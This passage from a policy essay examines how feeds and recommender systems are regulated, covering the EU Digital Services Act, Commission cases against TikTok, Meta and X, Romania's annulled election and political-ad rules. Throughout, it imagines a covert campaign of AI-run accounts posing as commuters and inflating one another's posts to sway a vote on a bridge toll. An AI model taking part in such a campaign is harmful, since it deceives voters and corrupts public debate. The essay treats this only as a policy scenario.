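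Exemptions could reduce these drawbacks, but they tend to bring back judgments about content. If a state exempts news, someone has to decide what counts as news, and the toll operator can set up a site that looks like a local newspaper. If it exempts only established news organizations, it favors them over a resident with a phone who reaches the bridge first. Exempting government accounts would be simpler to administer, but it would let the transport department argue for the toll with no limit on its reach while its critics faced one. Exempting only emergency alerts would avoid that, provided someone checked that the department used the exemption only for emergencies.

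A legislature can also soften a limit without looking at content. It could shorten the pause, raise the threshold or exempt private groups. It could let people choose to see paused posts, which would answer the objection that the government had cut off a willing audience. These changes would help the marchers, but they would also help the campaign, which a one-hour pause with a high threshold would barely affect. Limits on accounts under common control burden real speakers less, because most people don't run 500 accounts, but mistaken detection could still silence some of them.

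### Should feeds be left to the market?

In *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms*, the free-market think tank R Street Institute makes a broader case against regulating feeds, arguing that many of the proposed laws would make services worse. The Filter Bubble Transparency Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from 2021, would have required platforms to offer a feed that used no data about users except what they had explicitly provided for that purpose. R Street says the bill would have covered small services such as AllTrails, which recommends hiking trails and needs to know where people are.

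That is a good objection to the bill, but a legislature could meet it by covering only large social media platforms and letting them use location. A size threshold is neutral toward content, though it might push the campaign onto smaller platforms. R Street's concern also applies less to pauses and sharing limits, which leave personalized recommendations in place most of the time.

R Street's main legal argument is that regulating algorithms means regulating speech, because ranking is an editorial choice. Tam replies that the government may still impose time, place and manner rules on protected speech, so a neutral, narrow limit could survive in court even if every feed is expression. The first federal rulings on SB 976 also suggest that ranking based only on users' behavior may not be speech. A flat cap could still be struck down, because the state would have to show that the cap doesn't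 restrict far more speech than necessary.

The two sides also disagree about whether feeds do much harm. R Street points out that people who switched to a chronological feed in one experiment became more likely to click on partisan news, and that television and political elites may spread more misinformation than social media. The best replies come from two other experiments. Switching on X's algorithm changed some of people's political views, and Piccardi and colleagues found that a week of different ranking affected people's feelings. But these were modest effects on two outcomes, and neither experiment involved an AI swarm. R Street is right that these effects don't justify blaming feeds for polarization in general.

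R Street is also concerned about errors. A moderation system that was right 99.9% of the time would still make 350,000 mistakes a day on a platform with 350 million daily uploads. This is a reason to prefer neutral limits to content rules, because a program can count views without understanding satire. The same concern applies to automated searches for coordinated accounts, which would also make mistakes on a large scale.

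R Street prefers to rely on competition. People who disliked moderation during the pandemic could move to Truth Social or Rumble, and those who disliked Musk's changes to Twitter could move to Mastodon, Bluesky or Threads. Bluesky also lets users choose among feeds built by other people. Tam likes that feature too but doubts that the largest platforms will stop maximizing engagement on their own. They compete for people's time, so one that made its feed less compelling would lose users and advertising revenue to the others.

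Competition is least useful against a covert campaign, because people won't leave a platform over fake commuters they haven't noticed. The campaign's operator can also open accounts on Bluesky.

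## What has Europe's law on recommender systems achieved?

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, lets platforms rank posts but requires them to explain how they do it, offer an alternative and reduce the harm the ranking causes. It doesn't cap how many people may see a post. More than three years after the first large platforms had to comply, the European Commission has fined three companies under the law, but none for how a social feed ranks posts.

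### What platforms have to do

Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to state in their terms and conditions which factors matter most in deciding what users see, and why. Only small companies are exempt. If a platform offers several ways of ranking posts, users must be able to switch between them at any time. The control must be "directly and easily accessible" in the part of the service where the posts appear, as explained in *DSA complaint Youtube* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups.

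Under Article 38, services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must also offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling, which is the use of people's behavior or other personal data to choose what they see. According to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), this requirement covers personalized ads too. But the alternative feed need not be chronological. A platform could rank posts by overall popularity, which the toll campaign's agents could inflate by liking one another's posts.

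Under Articles 34 and 35, the most ambitious part of the law, the largest services must assess four kinds of "systemic risk" every year. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) lists these as illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; risks to civic debate, elections and public security; and risks to minors and public health. The services must consider how their recommender systems contribute to each risk and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against it.

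If a European city held a referendum on a bridge toll, a large platform would have to assess whether several hundred AI-run accounts could exploit its feed to distort the vote. Article 34 mentions inauthentic use and automated exploitation of a service. The platform could act on evidence that one operator controlled the accounts, without deciding whether any post was false. But the law leaves the platform to decide what to do about them, and the Commission can later find that it did too little.

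The same duties can apply to a chatbot. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026, with about 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to its register, *List designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*. Four months after designation, OpenAI will have to assess the risks of ChatGPT, which writes its own answers and so would not be covered by a limit on amplification. Because the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, OpenAI may argue that the duties do not cover some conversations.

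### Rules for systems, risks defined by content

On November 6, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's For You feed breaks the law through a "rabbit hole effect". The more someone interacts with one type of video, the more videos like it the feed recommends, according to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. The Commission thinks this can harm people's mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

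Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that every video in such a sequence may comply with TikTok's rules, because the harm comes from repetition. The Commission's objection is therefore closer to a limit on how often TikTok shows someone such videos than to a ban on them. TikTok could still host and recommend videos about loneliness, as long as it didn't show the same person thirty in a row.

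But the limit depends on the subject, since thirty cooking videos in a row would not raise the same concern, so someone has to sort videos by theme. TikTok says its "dispersion" software breaks up runs of similar videos on themes that could become harmful through repetition, but it doesn't disclose in its risk report how much repetition it allows. California's SB 976 restricts personalized recommendations for minors whatever the videos are about. The European approach interferes with fewer harmless videos, but a US court would probably call an order to disperse particular themes content-based.

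Elections make this harder because people can broadly agree that endless videos about self-harm are bad for a depressed teenager, but they disagree about which political posts endanger civic debate. The Commission supervises systems instead of ruling on individual posts, which reduces the danger of censorship. But it is still a political body, and a platform that wants to avoid a fine has a reason to guess what the Commission would like to see less of.

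### Four investigations and no final decision

The Commission has four main investigations that concern how social media feeds rank posts. The table gives their status as of the Commission's November 2026 register.

| Platform | Subject | Steps so far | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Addictive design and rabbit holes | Opened February 19, 2024; preliminary findings February 6 and November 6, 2026 | No final decision |
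| TikTok | Election risks, especially in Romania | Opened December 17, 2024 | No preliminary finding |
| Facebook and Instagram | Addictive design, including personalized recommendations | Opened May 16, 2024; preliminary findings July 10, 2026 | No final decision |
| X | Risks from its recommender system | Opened December 18, 2023; extended January 26, 2026 | No preliminary finding on this issue |

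A preliminary finding is an accusation the company can answer. If the Commission confirms it, the fine can reach 6% of the company's worldwide annual revenue. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA* reports that the February finding called for changes to the app's basic design, including its recommender system. TikTok called the finding "categorically false", according to Lexology Pro's *TikTok to challenge "categorically false" DSA addictive design findings* (2026).

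Officials described the November finding as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). The finding came almost three years after regulators opened the case.

The extended investigation of X is the most relevant to AI. It covers the company's switch to a recommender system built on Grok, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. If a language model selects the posts people see, its biases could affect millions of feeds, including in ways X's engineers didn't intend. The DSA lets the Commission demand internal documents and access to algorithms, so it can look for these biases with far better evidence than outside researchers have.

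None of the fines so far has been for a platform's recommender system. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, and in 2026 it fined two shopping sites, Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million). It has also accepted binding promises from TikTok to make its advertising more transparent and to withdraw a rewards program that paid people to watch videos. Neither promise changed how TikTok's For You feed ranks political posts.

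### Romania's annulled election

Romania offers the closest real test of the law against something like the toll campaign. Călin Georgescu, an independent, unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election on November 24, 2024, and the Constitutional Court annulled the result on December 6. *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024) says the court relied partly on intelligence findings about Russian influence operations. Romanian officials had sent the Commission documents describing large disinformation campaigns on TikTok, allegedly amplified by bots.

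The Commission responded quickly at first. On December 5 it ordered TikTok to preserve its data, and twelve days later it opened a formal case. According to the European Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024), the case concerns whether TikTok did enough to stop coordinated accounts and automated tools from exploiting its recommender system, as well as TikTok's policies on political ads and paid political content.

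Progress then slowed, and the DSA sets no deadline for finishing an investigation. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* reported that in January 2026 the Commission was still gathering and reviewing evidence. On October 8, 2026, a Commission spokesman said the Commission was still asking TikTok for a lot of evidence and that other European elections might supply more, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026).

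Romania held a new election in May 2025, so a decision will come too late to affect either vote. Preparation may have helped more. In March 2025 the Romanian regulator, ANCOM, held a stress test in which platforms and officials practiced for the new election. Romanian authorities had made less use of the law in the first election. Lupu (2026) reports in *Eșecul prevenției online în 2024* that they asked for the Commission's help with social media only after the first round of voting.

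The delay also leaves the public without an official account of what happened. TikTok says that in 2024 it removed six covert networks aimed at Romanian audiences, but that figure doesn't show how many people the networks reached or persuaded. Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs the European Parliament's special committee on protecting democracy, urged the Commission to publish the results of its platform investigations. Her request is reasonable, because a court annulled a national election and voters still can't judge how much TikTok's feed contributed to the result.

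### Do people use the other feed?

There seems to be no public figure for how many Europeans choose a feed without profiling. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* surveyed 6,217 people in six countries, of which only Germany is in the EU, and about 20% said they would opt out of personalized recommendations. Far fewer may do so. Chapman and Steinberg found that fewer than 2% of minors used many of the optional safety tools on Meta's platforms and TikTok, judging by internal documents released in US lawsuits. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's summary of their report, 1.5% of TikTok users turned on screen-time breaks between January 2024 and January 2025. People may like a feed without profiling better than screen-time tools, but they also have to find it and turn it on.

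Suppose a platform would recommend a toll post to 5,000 people who don't follow its author. About 1,000 fewer people would see it if 20% of users had switched to a feed of accounts they follow, and about 100 fewer if 2% had. This assumes that people who switch are as likely as anyone else to have seen the post. The experiments on established users of X and Meta's platforms suggest that even people who switch may keep their political views for some time.

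Platforms can also make the option hard to use. The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram did not respect people's choice of a chronological feed. In October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam ruled in fast-track proceedings that Meta had broken Article 27 by not making the feed without profiling directly and easily accessible, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. According to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026), the court also held that the choice has to last. It said that making people choose again each time they open the app causes "choice fatigue" and undermines their autonomy.

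The DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for independent audits, and Meta's auditors had been easier to satisfy than the Dutch court. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) quotes the accounting firm EY as confirming that Facebook's control was available and "directly and easily accessible". The auditors had checked that the control existed, but not how people experienced it. The Dutch case suggests that lawsuits by users' groups may enforce Articles 27 and 38 faster than the Commission does. EDRi made a similar argument about access to YouTube's alternative feed in a complaint filed in March 2026.

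### Has the law changed what people see?

The law's effects are hard to judge because platforms publish little about results. Chapman and Steinberg found that the first two years of risk assessments contained no measures of whether safeguards worked, even though internal documents show that Meta and TikTok measure users' behavior in great detail. TikTok, for example, says its safeguards lower the risk to users' well-being from medium-high to medium. It supports that rating partly with the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that dispersion, which spaces out videos on the same theme, deals with videos that don't break the rules. Removal figures therefore can't show whether users still get many videos on one theme.

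Outside researchers have found one probable effect. The DSA bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know are minors. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) tested what TikTok shows minors and found few formal ads and no sign that profiling had determined which ones they saw. But videos by influencers and brands still matched minors' interests, because the law's definition of an advertisement doesn't cover such videos. The researchers did not compare feeds from before and after the law took effect, so the result is consistent with compliance but doesn't prove that the law reduced profiling-based ads.

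The gap also matters for politics. If an operator pays a popular commuter to complain about the toll, the post looks unpaid, and the recommender system can treat it like any other video.

There is less evidence on political feeds. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used 68 accounts controlled by language models to imitate users interested in subjects such as climate change and vaccines. TikTok's recommendations quickly moved toward popular, safe topics, but on US politics they drifted toward one side. The study describes TikTok in 2026 and can't show what would have happened without the DSA.

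### A German court holds Meta liable

European law also exposes platforms to lawsuits over what users and advertisers post. Like Section 230, the DSA protects a platform from liability for other people's illegal content, but the DSA does so only if the platform didn't know about the content and removes it promptly after finding out.

On September 17, 2026, a German court held Meta liable for fake ads on Facebook and Instagram. The ads used a company's logo and pictures of its founder without permission to promote allegedly fraudulent investments. According to *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability* (Johnson, 2026), the court reasoned that Meta controls third-party ads through its algorithms and advertising practices. The court relied on a judgment of the EU's highest court. By Johnson's account, that judgment held that platforms can lose their protection from liability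 if their algorithms determine which content to show and in what order.

Johnson, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, calls this an unworkable standard. Software ranks ads automatically, so ranking an ad doesn't mean anyone at Meta knew it was illegal. Johnson also argues that such rulings do nothing to deter fraudsters. They could lead platforms to give up targeted ads, which would leave users with irrelevant ads and make it harder for small businesses to find customers.

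The objection about knowledge is strong for ordinary posts but weaker for ads, because a platform takes money for each ad and can check the buyer before showing it. Johnson's claim that liability doesn't help with fraud is also doubtful, since a platform that is liable for scam ads has a reason to reject them. But if courts extended the reasoning to every ranked post, the protection would cover very little, which is also the main worry about *Anderson* in the US.

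The ruling would still do little against the toll campaign. A platform that loses the protection is liable only for illegal content, and most of the toll posts are lawful opinions.

### When platforms stopped selling political ads

Another EU law, the regulation on political advertising, covers paid reach. Since October 10, 2025, it has required each political ad to carry a label and a notice of who paid for it, how much they spent and whether they targeted it. Advertisers may target people online only with data those people provided themselves and agreed to have used for political ads. They may not profile people by sensitive traits such as ethnicity or political opinions. The law also bars sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote.

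These rules were meant to make paid campaigning visible, but the largest ad sellers left the market. Google announced in 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU. Meta followed in 2025, and its ban also covers ads on social issues. Both companies complained that the rules were too broad or too difficult to apply. TikTok already banned political ads.

This outcome probably limited ordinary campaigning more than manipulation. Suppose a cycling group with 300 followers supports the toll and has $2,000 to spend. At $50 per 1,000 views, the price campaign practitioners quoted for YouTube ads, it could have bought 40,000 views under its own name before Google and Meta stopped selling them. A swarm that relies on unpaid posts loses nothing, and a politician with a million followers gains an advantage over a newcomer.

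The withdrawal does remove one tool for AI persuasion. A campaign in the EU can no longer openly buy Meta ads to find people who will argue with a chatbot, as Chen and colleagues did. It could still try to disguise the purpose of its ads or pay influencers. TikTok's ban was in force before Romania's 2024 election, yet the Commission's case covers how the company handled paid political content. A ban can lead campaigns to pay for persuasion that carries no label, so neither voters nor regulators can see who paid.

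### Why European rulings don't transfer

European courts would judge these laws differently from American courts. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but allows restrictions that have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and are "necessary in a democratic society". Judges ask whether the government's reasons are good enough and whether the restriction is proportionate to the aim. The content of the speech affects that judgment, but no separate test like strict scrutiny applies whenever a law refers to content. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds the Commission, protects expression in a similar way.

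In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights voted nine to eight to uphold a ban on paid political ads on television and radio. It accepted that Britain could prevent wealthy groups from distorting public debate, an aim that the US Supreme Court rejected in *Buckley* and *Citizens United*. But the European court requires such restrictions to be proportionate, and in *Bowman v. the United Kingdom* (1998) it ruled against a law that stopped ordinary people from spending more than £5 to publicize candidates' positions before an election.

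An American state therefore can't defend a reach rule by pointing to a similar European law. A duty to reduce "risks to civic discourse" would face strict scrutiny if it made platforms demote particular political posts. Even a duty to report on risks could be vulnerable, since in 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Requiring platforms to describe the main factors in a ranking formula, as Article 27 does, would be easier to defend because they could comply without giving an opinion on anyone's speech.
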